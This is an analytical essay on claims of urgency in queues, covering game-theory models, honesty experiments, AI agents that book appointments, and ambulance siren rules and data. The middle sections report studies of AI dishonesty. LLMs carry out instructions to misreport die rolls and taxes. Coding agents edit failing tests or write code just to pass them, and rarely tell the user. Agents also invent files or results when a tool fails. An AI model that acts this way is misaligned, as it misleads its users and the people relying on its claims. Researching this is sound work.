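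Either way, the offer becomes weaker evidence of urgency if claimants learn the experiment's result. Suppose one person in ten takes the $10. The offer then costs $1 on average, so someone who would lose only $2 by waiting can afford to make it in every line. People don't usually collect statistics on this, but an agent that made offers for thousands of users could. The offer would then become nearly cheap talk, because most customers are decent enough not to take the money.

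### Why selfish strangers would refuse

Allon and Hanany asked whether people might let others go ahead of them in line purely out of self-interest. One of their examples is a paediatrician in Haifa whose door had a sign asking people to let more urgent cases go first, which left those waiting to decide whom to believe.

In the model, a customer's visit is sometimes urgent and sometimes not, and only the customer knows which. An arriving customer either joins the end of the line or asks to go ahead, starting with the last person and moving forward until somebody refuses. A refusal carries no penalty for either side, except that the person who asked stays behind whoever refused. Customers care only about keeping the burden of their own waiting low.

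If these customers meet only once, first come, first served is the only possible result. Suppose one customer is willing to let people ahead. If anybody asks, that customer loses time and gets nothing back, so refusing would be better. If nobody asks, the others should start, since asking might work and loses them nothing. Either way, someone could do better by acting differently, so willingness to give way can't be part of an equilibrium. A true claim of urgency doesn't help, because a customer who isn't in a hurry would say the same thing.

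This is plainly too gloomy as a description of people, since half of the 120 people at Langer's photocopier let a stranger go first. They may have been following, out of habit, a rule that benefits people who do meet again, or they may have wanted something besides a short wait.

### How repeated visits can make honesty pay

Now suppose the same customers keep coming back. They could follow a norm of letting anyone with an urgent visit go first, and of all refusing every request from then on if they catch anyone making a false claim. This threat is believable because a customer gains nothing by giving way once the others refuse.

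Whether a customer should lie on a non-urgent visit depends on what the lie saves today and what the loss of the norm would cost later. Both are easy to write down if urgent and non-urgent visits take equally long to serve on average. The symbols are:

- *cH* is the cost of a minute's waiting on an urgent visit, and *cL* is the cost on a non-urgent one.
- *a* is the share of visits that are urgent, the same for every customer.
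- *d* is how much a cost on the next visit matters compared with the same cost today, between 0 (not at all) and 1 (just as much).
- *w* is the number of minutes a customer saves, on average, by going ahead instead of joining the end.

A lie on a non-urgent visit saves *w* minutes, which are worth *cL* × *w*.

The norm doesn't change the average wait, because the server does the same amount of work in either order. It only moves waiting time from urgent visits to the others. Compared with first come, first served, an urgent visit becomes (1 − *a*) × *w* minutes shorter and a non-urgent visit becomes *a* × *w* minutes longer. Weighting each kind of visit by how often it happens and what a minute costs, the average gain per visit is:

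*a* × *cH* × (1 − *a*)*w* − (1 − *a*) × *cL* × *aw* = *a*(1 − *a*)(*cH* − *cL*)*w*

A liar loses this gain on every future visit. The next one counts *d*, the one after that *d*², and so on, and these add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays if the future loss is at least as large as today's saving. The *w* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves Allon and Hanany's condition:

*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ [*cL*/(*cH* − *cL*)] × [1/(*a*(1 − *a*))]

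*d* can also represent the chance that a customer comes back after each visit, if customers care about the future as much as the present. Then *d*/(1 − *d*) is the average number of visits still to come. With *cH* = 5 and *cL* = 1, the first bracket is 1/4, and the condition gives these thresholds.

| Share of visits that are urgent (*a*) | Future visits needed, on average | Smallest *d* |
|---|---|---|
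| 0.2 | 1.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

The norm is easiest to keep up when half of all visits are urgent. At 95 percent, going ahead is worth little because nearly everybody else goes ahead too, and at 5 percent, customers hardly ever need the favour themselves. The threshold is 0.84 in both cases. If a minute's wait were only twice as bad on an urgent visit as on an ordinary one, customers would need four future visits instead of one to keep up the norm, even at *a* = 0.5.

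These conditions are easy to meet in a family doctor's waiting room but unrealistic for a tourist in a foreign airport. Even where they are met, people may not let each other go first. Refusal by everyone is also an equilibrium, however often the group's members meet, and no single customer can change that by letting others ahead. Allon and Hanany suggest that managers can help by endorsing the norm, with a sign like the one in Haifa or by leaving out the ropes that mark the line.

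Allon and Hanany show that customers too impatient to sustain the full norm can still sustain a less generous one that works better than first come, first served. Customers might, for example, let urgent people ahead only while the line is short, which limits how much anyone can gain by lying.

### When only the next person notices

So far every customer learns of a lie, which is unrealistic for a line at a bank. Allon and Hanany therefore study a harder case, where only the customer right behind the liar finds out. That customer can't warn the others, but can refuse every later request and claim priority on every visit, urgent or not. On a non-urgent visit, the next person in line sees this false claim and starts doing the same. The punishment spreads from customer to customer until nobody gives way any more.

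To an observer, this would look exactly like priority inflation. In the model, though, later claimants are reacting to earlier ones, and the prospect of this collapse is supposed to deter anyone from lying first. Customers in the model can also all start trusting each other again after an event they all notice at once, such as the arrival of a new clerk.

Here, patience no longer always helps. Impatient customers still lie, but very patient customers would rather tolerate one false claim than join in punishing it, because that would speed up the collapse of the norm and hurt them too. If everyone reasons this way, liars face little risk of punishment.

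In one numerical example with ten customers, where waiting costs $10 per unit of time on an urgent visit and $0.20 on an ordinary one, the norm held at a *d* of about 0.6. It failed at 0.5 because customers would lie, and at 0.7 because they wouldn't punish. When Allon and Hanany halved the cost of urgent visits to $5, the norm held at 0.8 and 0.9 but not at 0.7 or 0.95. The range of *d* that works also widens when the server is less busy, because lying then saves less time.

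### A claimant that never gives way

The model relies on customers being alike, on each of them giving way on some visits and going ahead on others, and on somebody finding out afterwards whether a claim was true. In Allon and Hanany's example, a traveller begs to go ahead at airport security, and the others come through later to find the traveller sitting in a terminal restaurant. None of these conditions is safe to assume when an AI agent asks to go ahead.

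Suppose agents make half of all visits and always get priority. Their only job is to get their users served, and nobody can ask them to give up a place. People make the other half of visits, and half of those are urgent, so three quarters of all visits have priority. Compared with first come, first served, a person on an urgent visit saves only a quarter of *w*, and a person on a non-urgent visit loses three quarters of it. Counting each minute of waiting as 5 on an urgent visit and 1 on a non-urgent visit, as before, the norm's average value to a person is 0.5 × 5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.75, or 0.25 per minute of *w*, down from 1. People would need four future visits, instead of one, for honesty to be worthwhile. If agents made two thirds of all visits, the norm's value would be zero, and above that share people would do better to refuse everybody.

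This could happen even if every agent's claim were true, because people would still be giving way to claimants who never give way to them. Allon and Hanany consider groups that differ in how often their members have urgent visits, and find that the norm can survive with adjusted numbers, but everyone in those groups sometimes has a visit that can wait. If people could recognise agents, they might keep the norm among themselves and refuse only the agents, but then they would also be refusing users with real emergencies.

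Whether an agent only asks to go first and never gives way depends on how people build and use it. Its user may let strangers go ahead at the airport throughout the year. A designer could also have the agent give way. For instance, when a clinic asks for volunteers to reschedule, the agent could, with the user's permission, move their appointment from Tuesday to Thursday.

Finding out afterwards looks like the harder problem. It's already unlikely with people, since a traveller has to be unlucky to meet the same people in the restaurant. With an agent, the other patients never meet the agent or its user. The doctor may notice that the complaint was mild, but can't easily tell the next clinic. Allon and Hanany point out that customers must be more patient if some lies go unnoticed, and how much more follows from the condition. If others notice only one lie in ten, the expected punishment is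 a tenth as large, so the number of future visits needed is ten times as large. At *a* = 0.5, that number rises from 1 to 10, and the smallest *d* rises from 0.50 to 0.91.

A new account would let an agent escape a punishment aimed at it alone, but not one in which everyone stops letting others go first. That collective punishment works even if nobody knows who lied, but the threat of it only deters claimants who will need the favour later and take this into account. An agent that starts each errand from scratch, with instructions to get today's appointment, has no later visits of its own to consider, even if its user has many.

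Agents can also make false claims too quickly for people to respond. In Allon and Hanany's model, each customer has at most one request at a time, with a long gap before the next, so people can react to one lie before the liar can tell another. An agent that writes to forty clinics in a morning has made all its claims before anyone has compared them. The model leaves out any reluctance to lie, so nothing else in it would restrain such an agent.

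### Do people's judgements follow the model?

People waiting in line can't be solving for *d*, but they might still have a sense of when a norm of giving way would be in everyone's interest. *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* (White, Bhui and colleagues, 2024) tested this with cartoons of schoolchildren lining up for a snack. In each story, a child wanted to go to the front for a different reason. One girl, for example, already had her snack and just needed a napkin. American adults said whether it was OK for the child to go ahead, how bad waiting would be for the child, and how often such a situation comes up. After attention checks, 48 people remained in the first study and 200 in the second.

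White and colleagues put the answers into Allon and Hanany's condition. They used the rating of how bad waiting would be as *cH*, fixed *cL* at 1, used the rating of frequency as *a*, and estimated *d* from the data. Each story's "equilibrium strength" was the amount by which the left side of the condition exceeded the right. It should be higher for the stories in which people approve of going ahead.

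Equilibrium strength alone predicted the judgements rather badly. A much simpler rule did better: people disapprove if the child would get a snack by going ahead. White and colleagues think this rule protects the line's function, which is to give the reward to whoever waits. They compared the explanations using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Equilibrium strength alone scored 0.9, the snack rule alone −12.5, and the two together −21.2, so equilibrium strength did improve on the snack rule alone. An ordinary regression on the same ratings scored −16.1, which suggests that the formula itself is of some use.

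The second study included children who had already done part of the waiting or received part of the reward. One had waited his full turn and got a bag in which half the cookies were crushed. Another had left the line halfway to play with toys. Accounting for these details improved the score from −1.4 to −16.0, so people seem to see earning the place as a matter of degree.

The best version of the model in each study correlated above 0.9 with the average judgements, but White and colleagues fitted it to those same judgements, and they found large differences between individuals that the averages hide. The stories also don't fit the model very well, because a child who got crushed cookies is owed something, and there is nothing equivalent in Allon and Hanany's line. More importantly for urgency claims, participants read each child's reason as part of the story, so they never had to decide whether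 to believe it.

If the snack rule carries over to adults, it would count against most agents. An agent that asks a busy engineer where a file is kept is like the girl with the napkin, but one that wants the last appointment is asking for what everyone else in line wants, without having waited for it.

### The rival explanation from reciprocity

Fagundes (2017), in *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line*, starts from the fact that lines are orderly even among strangers who are unlikely to meet again, which Allon and Hanany's single-meeting case gets wrong. Scholars usually explain informal rules by pointing to close-knit groups, whose members can punish each other later, but that doesn't explain order among strangers. Fagundes argues that people tend to be strong reciprocators, who cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off and they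 can expect nothing in return. On this view, people respect the line because others do, and they get angrier at intruders than the lost minutes would justify.

Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, surveyed people lining up overnight for good places at U2 concerts, 238 in Philadelphia and 206 in Atlanta. The fans said they would be just as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead, even though an intruder behind them would not move them back. But Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco also suggested a selfish reason, since any intrusion might throw the whole line into chaos and put the fans' own places at risk. Allon and Hanany take the fans' anger as support for their model, in which customers punish lies that did them no harm.

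People act less fiercely than they talk. Nobody reacted in about half of Milgram's cases, and customers with two people between them and the intruder almost never did. Committed punishers would have reacted more often. Reciprocity explains kindness better than it explains punishment. Most of Oberholzer-Gee's customers gave up some of their time and refused payment, and the selfish customers in the model would have done neither in a single meeting.

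Under the two explanations, people would respond differently to agents that never give way. Selfish customers would go on letting them through until doing so no longer benefited them, which in the earlier example happens when agents make two thirds of all visits. Reciprocators might stop much sooner, once they noticed that agents never return the favour, and they might refuse true claims along with false ones. An experiment could distinguish the two by having an agent visibly give up its user's place to a stranger, in a line of people who will never meet it again. Reciprocators would then have a reason to treat the agent better, if they extend reciprocity to software at all, but selfish customers would not.

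## Honour systems: what changes when a machine makes the claim

The customers in Allon and Hanany's model are honest only when a lie would hurt them later, but real people often tell the truth even when it wouldn't. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled data from 90 experimental studies and found that people give up, on average, about three quarters of what they could gain by lying. They do so partly because they want to look honest, and partly because they dislike lying even when nobody would know. An honour system, which takes people at their word, depends on these motives, and it's not obvious that either still applies when software makes the claim.

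### A queue that takes people at their word

*On Customer (Dis-)Honesty in Unobservable Queues* (Estrada Rodriguez, Ibrahim and Zhan, 2025) models a priority queue in which customers say whether they deserve to go first and the manager can't check. She can only set a rule in advance for assigning places based on these claims, and she wants to minimise the total harm from delay. Each customer weighs the burden of waiting against the discomfort of lying.

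The researchers tested this in controlled experiments and found that people do bear a lying cost. Changes in waiting times did not affect how much people misreported, but changes in the scheduling rule did. The simplest version of the theory wouldn't predict this, because someone who weighed the minutes saved against a fixed lying cost would lie more as the wait grew. If the result carries over to a clinic, hiring another doctor would shorten the wait without making patients more honest, but changing the scheduling rule might make them more honest.

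People may also be less honest after they have waited. In *Unexpected waiting corrupts* (2024), people who had been kept waiting reported higher rolls of a die. An unexpected wait of 25 minutes raised the average report by one dot, as much as an expected wait of 100 minutes. These people had already waited and may have felt owed something, while a customer who claims priority is trying to avoid a wait.

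### Why it can help to reward people who say they can wait

Estrada Rodriguez and colleagues show that, under some conditions, the manager's best choice is an honour policy, which gives priority to everyone who claims to deserve it. Under other conditions, she does better with an upgrading policy, which also moves some of the people who admit they don't deserve priority into the fast queue.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Of 100 customers, 20 are urgent and 80 are not. The fast queue saves half an hour, which is worth 30 points to a customer who isn't urgent. (In a real line, the time saved would depend on how many people were in each queue.) Forty of the non-urgent customers lose 24 points if they lie, and the other forty lose 60.

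Under the honour policy, the first forty lie because 30 is more than 24. The fast queue then holds 60 people, only 20 of whom are urgent.

Now the manager announces that one in four of the customers who say they can wait will go into the fast queue anyway. An honest customer has a 25 percent chance of saving 30 points, so lying gains only 22.5 points more than telling the truth. That is less than 24, so nobody lies. The fast queue holds the 20 urgent customers and 20 upgraded ones, so half the customers in it are urgent.

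In general, if the manager upgrades a share *u* of the people who say they can wait, and the fast queue is worth *g* to them, a customer with lying cost *k* is honest when:

*k* ≥ (1 − *u*) × *g*

If the tempted customers had a lying cost of 12 instead of 24, the manager would have to upgrade at least 60 percent of the honest customers, or 48 people, to stop 40 from lying. She would do better to put up with the liars. If everybody's lying cost were above 30, she wouldn't need upgrades. Upgrading therefore helps most when many of the liars have a lying cost just under 30.

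The policy departs from cost-based priority because the manager knowingly puts some people who can wait ahead of people who can't. She accepts this because it keeps out a larger number of liars. The University of Luxembourg's *Priority queueing systems with deceptive customers* outlines a related model in which the manager can inspect customers at random. There too, it isn't always best to eliminate lying completely, even when inspections are free.

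AI agents could undermine upgrading in two ways. First, the policy can't influence a claimant that loses nothing by lying. If *k* is zero, the condition holds only when *u* is 1, which means upgrading everyone and leaving no priority. Second, an honest agent could tell four clinics that its user can wait. If each clinic independently upgraded one in four such patients, the user would have a 68 percent chance of at least one early appointment, and the agent could then cancel the others. Every statement would be true, but the clinics would have rewarded honesty with places that urgent patients needed.

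### How many people lie for an appointment

*Truth-Telling in a Priority Pricing Mechanism* (Thami, 2025) paired 696 Americans online to compete for two imaginary doctor's appointments, one immediate and one the next day. Each participant had a 25 percent chance of being urgent. The immediate appointment was worth $10 to an urgent patient and $3 to a non-urgent one, and the next-day appointment was worth half as much to each. Anyone who claimed urgency went ahead of anyone who didn't, and a random draw settled ties.

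When claims were free, 49 percent of participants in the non-urgent role said they were urgent. When a claim cost 75 cents, 26.7 percent still did, even though the fee cancelled the entire average gain from a false claim, which was exactly 75 cents. Thami knew which role each person had, so some of the honest half may have wanted to look good to a researcher.

Charging for urgency halved the lying, more or less, but it may still have been a bad deal for the patients. Dishonesty does harm when an urgent patient meets a non-urgent one who lies, and the draw puts the liar first. The urgent patient then loses $5 and the liar gains $1.50, a net loss of $3.50. Non-urgent liars made up 0.75 × 0.49, or about 37 percent, of all participants. The expected loss per pair is:

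2 × 0.25 × 0.37 × 0.5 × $3.50 ≈ $0.32

On average, each pair includes half an urgent patient and would pay 37.5 cents in fees even if the fee made everyone honest. On these figures, it's slightly cheaper to believe everybody and accept some lies. This counts the fees as lost, though, and the result could reverse if the clinic spent them on its patients.

By Thami's formula, the honour system loses this advantage when more than about 57 percent of non-urgent patients lie. If all of them lied, lying would cost 66 cents per pair. A clinic could cross the threshold without any patient becoming less honest, if enough patients left the booking to agents that always claimed urgency.

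Honest patients might also start lying if they suspect that they are competing with software that always claims urgency. In a later round, Thami offered a bonus that some participants could earn only if nine in ten members of their group had been truthful earlier, and others only if nine in ten had lied. With the fee, 18 percent of non-urgent participants lied when the bonus depended on honesty, and 35 percent when it depended on lying. Without the fee, the figures were 40 and 46 percent. A lie was worth the same whatever the other patient said, so selfish participants had no reason to care whether others lied. Thami concludes that people are more honest when they believe others are, although the participants may also have taken the bonus as a hint about how to behave.

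### Getting a machine to lie without asking it to

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested what people do when a machine can make a false statement for them. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. They either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

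| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program with rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to always 6 | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

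The 597 people in the first study could not choose the reporting method. In a second study of 801 people, those with access to a program could do the reporting themselves instead. About half used the program, and their honesty rates were much the same.

The last figure needs some care because the researchers counted only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings as honest, so anyone who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. But the pattern also holds for the average number reported. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, puts the share who cheated as much as possible with the dial at between a third and a half.

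Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions spare people the discomfort of spelling out a lie. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. They asked participants afterwards about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern in the answers. Participants who gave the machine rules had to spell out each false report, yet they still cheated more than those who reported in person, which the researchers hadn't expected.

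It also isn't clear that people ask a machine to cheat more than they would ask a person to. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English, once for a chatbot and once for a human agent. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no evidence that they asked the chatbot for more of it. A fourth study used a tax game, where participants declared their earnings and 35 percent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Here people did ask for slightly more cheating from the machine, wanting it to declare 83 percent of their income on average, compared with 85 percent for the human agent.

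The form of the instruction made a large difference, while the choice between a machine and a human made very little. This helps us guess how people will use agents to book things. A user who has to type "tell them I'm in pain" is in much the same position as the participants who wrote instructions, most of whom asked for honesty. A user who picks "as soon as possible" from a menu is closer to the participants who used the dial.

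The clinic's own software might also tempt people to cheat. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with another human. The paper's main result, however, is that people became more cooperative when they delegated to artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Delegation therefore doesn't always make people behave worse, though people on a waiting list have less reason to cooperate than people facing a shared loss.

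### Agents that rarely refuse

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether agents would carry out dishonest requests. They gave the written instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who earned a bonus for following them. When the instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, the human agents complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute's summary. In the tax game, the figures were 26 percent for people and 61 percent for GPT-4. Human agents and GPT-4 each behaved much the same whether the instructions were written for a person or a chatbot, so the difference doesn't come from how people phrased their requests.

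Replacing human agents with GPT-4 can more than double the number of lies, even when principals ask for exactly the same thing. About 15 percent of principals said they wanted full cheating on the die rolls. Out of 100 principals, human agents would carry out roughly 6 of those requests and GPT-4 would carry out 14.

The compliance rates in the tax game don't show how often agents cheated only partially. When principals asked for full cheating, human agents and GPT-4 each declared all the income 35 percent of the time. But human agents declared some of the income 39 percent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 4 percent of the time. A human assistant whose boss says "tell them it's an emergency" might tell the clinic that her boss would be very grateful for an early slot. A model that behaved like GPT-4 would almost always either refuse or say it was an emergency.

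Other models were no better on the die rolls. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. The researchers then tried three warnings. They reminded the model in general terms that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, told it that reporting the die inaccurately is dishonest, or prohibited it outright: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each warning either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or at the end of the principal's message.

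GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest with any of the warnings. The other three still cheated in most cases unless the flat ban came at the end of the principal's message. All the warnings in the principal's message worked fairly well on taxes, except with Llama. Köbis told Scientific American that the models' default safeguards had left them "very compliant with full dishonesty."

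A clinic can't add the warning that worked best, which named the exact lie and came with the user's own request, because only the user or the company that runs the agent can put it there. A clinic could print a ban on its booking form, and an agent would presumably read it, but Köbis and colleagues didn't test a ban from the party receiving the claim.

### Newer models, and lies nobody asked for

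The models in these experiments are now old. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested newer ones on a related problem, with a different design. The models were given coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly because a test was wrong. They could tell the user about the conflict, or cheat by editing the test or writing code just to satisfy it. Across 600 runs the models fell into two distinct groups, so it makes little sense to ask how honest AI agents are in general. The models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of the 264 cases where they cheated.

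In a separate part of the study, the models answered questions about what they would do in dilemmas, and their answers were only weakly related to how often they cheated. With so few models and two different kinds of task, the estimate of that relationship is very imprecise. Still, a clinic shouldn't rely on asking an agent whether it would ever exaggerate.

Those models cheated without being told to, and an agent could make a false claim of urgency in the same way. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed results, swapped in other sources without permission or made up files, and instructions against this helped only a little. An agent that couldn't open its user's calendar might likewise invent a deadline. No person would have chosen to lie, so the reluctance of the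 user and the clinic's staff to lie wouldn't prevent it. *DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral and tempting versions of tasks in 28 professional scenarios and finds that pressure, incentives, opportunity and conflict all affect how agents deceive.

### Could an agent be more honest than its user?

Almost half of Thami's non-urgent patients lied when lying carried no penalty. An agent that refused to make any false claim would do much better, for every user on every errand. Such an agent is plausible. GPT-4 refused to cheat at all in about a third of the tax cases where its principal wanted it to cheat fully, and a blunt enough instruction made newer models mostly honest. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that reasoning before answering makes several open-weight models more honest in moral dilemmas. But a line about honesty in the prompt didn't stop the models in the cheap-talk benchmark from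 adding their bias.

As in that benchmark, the agents in the die-roll study knew the truth. An agent that books appointments often has only its user's word, and the truth of its claim then depends on her honesty.

But the agent could ask her, "Would waiting until Thursday do you any harm, and what harm?" To claim urgency falsely, she would then have to state the falsehood herself, which "as soon as possible" did not require. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point, that whoever designs a rule can use people's aversion to lying by asking for an explicit statement. The gap between 75 percent honesty with explicit rules and 15 percent with the dial suggests that the effect could be large, though it would probably not bring honesty back to the 95 percent seen when people reported for themselves.

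A company has little reason to make its agent ask this question, because asking slows the user down and loses her some places in the queue. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed principals the agents' past reports and let them choose among the agents. The principals preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. In each of the two studies with written instructions, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, and this preference was strongest among honest participants. If the same holds for appointments, the claims that reach a clinic through agents will come disproportionately from people who were already more willing to exaggerate.

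## Ambulances: right of way tied to a licensed vehicle

A clinic that can't tell which agents are honest could vet claimants in advance instead of judging each claim. Road traffic works this way. A driver who hears a siren pulls over without knowing how serious the patient's condition is. The siren is a claim of urgency that only certain vehicles may make, so the driver only has to recognise the vehicle.

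### Who may sound a siren, and who must stop for it

Section 21055 of the California Vehicle Code exempts the driver of an authorised emergency vehicle from many traffic rules while answering an emergency call, carrying out a rescue or chasing a suspect. The exemption also covers driving to a fire alarm, but not returning from one. The driver must show a red light at the front and sound the siren when reasonably necessary, and may not sound it otherwise.

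Section 21806 requires other drivers to yield the right-of-way, pull over to the right, and "remain stopped until the authorized emergency vehicle has passed." They may not first consider whether the emergency is serious enough. Pedestrians must go to the nearest curb.

Even with the right of way, an ambulance driver still has "the duty to drive with due regard for the safety of all persons" on the road under Section 21056, and is answerable for "an arbitrary exercise of the privileges". A siren doesn't excuse a driver who speeds through a red light without looking. Police officers who drive without due regard can face civil and criminal liability, according to the California Highway Patrol's *HPG 70.14*. Section 21057 bars officers from using sirens to escort other vehicles, except to preserve life or to move supplies and personnel in a declared emergency.

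Germany's road traffic regulations (in the text juris hosts for the federal justice ministry) set a stricter test for the crew. An ambulance may use its blue light and siren together only when utmost haste is necessary to save lives or prevent serious harm to health. (Other permitted purposes include catching fugitives and saving valuable property.) All other road users must then clear the way immediately. As in California, the crew must take due account of public safety.

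In California, a crew on its way to an emergency call meets the first condition even if the problem turns out to be minor. The German rule instead depends on how badly someone needs help. The two rules work the same way on the road, because other drivers can't check whether there was a call or how badly the patient needs help.

Officials also control who gets the equipment. The Bavarian interior ministry's guidance, *AH-StVO* (2009), limits blue lights and sirens to the operational and command vehicles of the fire, disaster and rescue services. Local first-aid groups can obtain exemptions for other vehicles under a rule published by Gesetze Bayern. If a vehicle also has other uses, its owner must remove the light and siren for those trips, and the authorities can demand a logbook in doubtful cases.

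These rules make impostors rare and easy to punish. An ambulance is expensive, conspicuous and easy to trace, and someone who fitted a siren to a family car would have to break the law in public. But an ambulance crew can switch on its siren for a sprained ankle, and the drivers who pull over won't know that the call isn't urgent.

### How often crews use the siren

US ambulance crews use lights and sirens on 74 percent of their trips to patients, but they give a potentially lifesaving treatment on only 6.9 percent of calls. Both figures come from *Joint Statement on Lights & Siren Vehicle Operations on Emergency Medical Services* (Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues, 2022), which more than a dozen medical, fire and ambulance organisations endorsed.

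*The impact of using time critical intervention‐based dispatch thresholds* (Jarvis, Johns and colleagues, 2024) puts national siren use at 86 percent rather than 74 percent. The 74 percent comes from a national database to which thousands of ambulance agencies report, while the 86 percent comes from 1,187 agencies that bought their record-keeping software from one company. Customers of another software company used sirens on 65 percent of responses, according to ImageTrend's *Lights and Sirens Usage Across the Nation* (2021).

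The measured rate of siren use depends on the mix of agencies and, to a lesser extent, on what counts as using a siren. In the US national records for 2016, fire departments used sirens on 87 percent of responses, and community and other nonprofit services on 66 percent (Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues, 2018, *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk*). In the same records, crews had the siren on for the whole trip in 74 percent of responses, and for at least part of it in 77 percent.

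Watanabe and colleagues also divided the responses into fifths by how often each agency used its sirens. Crews used sirens on 99 percent of responses in the top fifth and 46 percent in the bottom fifth. Patients are unlikely to differ that much between agencies, so much of the gap probably comes from local policy and habit.

Ambulance siren use doesn't look like a case of priority inflation, at least not recently. *Following the Science*, a US government webinar (Kupas, Patterson and Bryson, 2017), reported that siren use on the way to patients stayed the same from 2010 to 2015. As in the cheap-talk model, most requests can carry the top priority label without it spreading to the rest.

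The webinar also lists the reasons people give for using sirens: they save time, a medical emergency calls for them, contracts require crews to arrive in under eight minutes, insurance requires them, the public expects them, and staff might quit if the job stops being fun. The last four reasons apply no matter how serious the patient's condition is.

### What the siren gains and what it risks

Sirens save less time than most people would guess. Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies, with average savings of 42 seconds to 3.8 minutes. Even 42 seconds could matter for a patient whose heart has stopped, but few calls are that urgent.

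Watanabe and colleagues compared crash rates with and without sirens, using 19 million trips to patients and 14 million trips to hospital. The last column adjusts for differences such as the type of agency, the location and the time of day.

| Trip | Crashes per 100,000 trips, no siren | Crashes per 100,000 trips, siren | Odds of a crash with siren, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the patient | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.5 times as high |
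| To the hospital | 7.0 | 17.1 | 2.9 times as high |

The table includes only crashes that delayed the ambulance, so it leaves out minor bumps. It also leaves out collisions between other vehicles that a passing ambulance causes. One survey that Kupas and colleagues cite estimated about four of those for every crash that involves an emergency vehicle. On the other hand, crews may use sirens more in heavy traffic, where crashes are more likely anyway, and the adjustment may not fully correct for this.

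Crews used sirens nearly five times as often on the way to patients as on the way to hospital. Yet if sirens caused the whole raw difference in crash rates between trips with and without them, they caused about 320 crashes on the way to hospital in the 2016 records and only about 120 on the way to patients. An agency that wanted to prevent crashes would do best to start with trips to hospital, when the crew has already examined the patient and can tell whether a siren is worthwhile.

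Sirens may also influence people at the hospital. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* links sirens to faster brain scans after arrival, but not to faster treatment with clot-dissolving drugs or surgery. Driving speed can't explain the faster scans, because the times are measured from arrival. Crews may use sirens for patients who look worse, or hospital staff may move faster when an ambulance arrives with its siren on.

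If staff do treat the siren as a sign of need, overuse could eventually make them stop doing so. An article in ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency doctors, raises a similar concern that other drivers don't clear the way because they encounter sirens too often. It suggests that this "alarm fatigue" might fade if crews used sirens less. This is plausible, but it is a concern rather than a measured effect.

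### Dispatchers have to decide before they know

A crew that turns on its siren is usually acting on a claim that began with a phone call. The caller describes a problem, and a dispatcher asks questions and assigns the call a category, which determines whether the crew uses the siren. The dispatcher can't see the patient, and the caller may be frightened or mistaken.

Ambulance crews use sirens much less often once they have seen the patient. In the figures from the 2017 webinar, they used sirens on 76.5 percent of trips to patients but only 22.7 percent of trips to hospital. The trips aren't fully comparable, since crews can start treatment before driving to the hospital, but much of the difference probably comes from crews having found out what was wrong.

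Emergency dispatchers often give urgent priority to patients who don't need it, and sometimes fail to give it to patients who do. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* compared dispatchers' decisions in Quebec City from 2021 to 2023 with what paramedics found on arrival. Dispatchers had given urgent priority to 74.5 percent of the patients who did not need it, and had missed more than 5 percent of those who did. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* found that dispatchers gave high priority to 89 percent of the injured patients who did not need it, and that only 38 percent of the patients given high priority needed it.

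Dispatchers may be deciding well even when the rate of false alarms is high. *Lights-And-Siren Response?* (Clawson and Patterson, 2022) explains the reasoning of the organisation that sets many dispatch protocols. A patient with a suspected heart attack generally gets a siren because the heart might stop on the way, and seconds would then count. A heart attack alone doesn't require that speed. Most such patients will turn out not to have needed the siren, but the dispatcher can't know which ones.

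Let *V* be the benefit of a siren to a patient who needs one, *R* the harm each siren trip does through crashes and disruption, and *p* the chance that a given patient needs one. A siren is worthwhile when *p* × *V* is larger than *R*, which means *p* is larger than *R*/*V*. If *V* is 50 times *R*, the dispatcher should order a siren whenever the chance of need is above 2 percent. Most siren trips will then be unnecessary, even though every decision was right. So we can't conclude from the 6.9 percent figure alone that crews overuse sirens. We would need evidence that some categories of call fall below the threshold.

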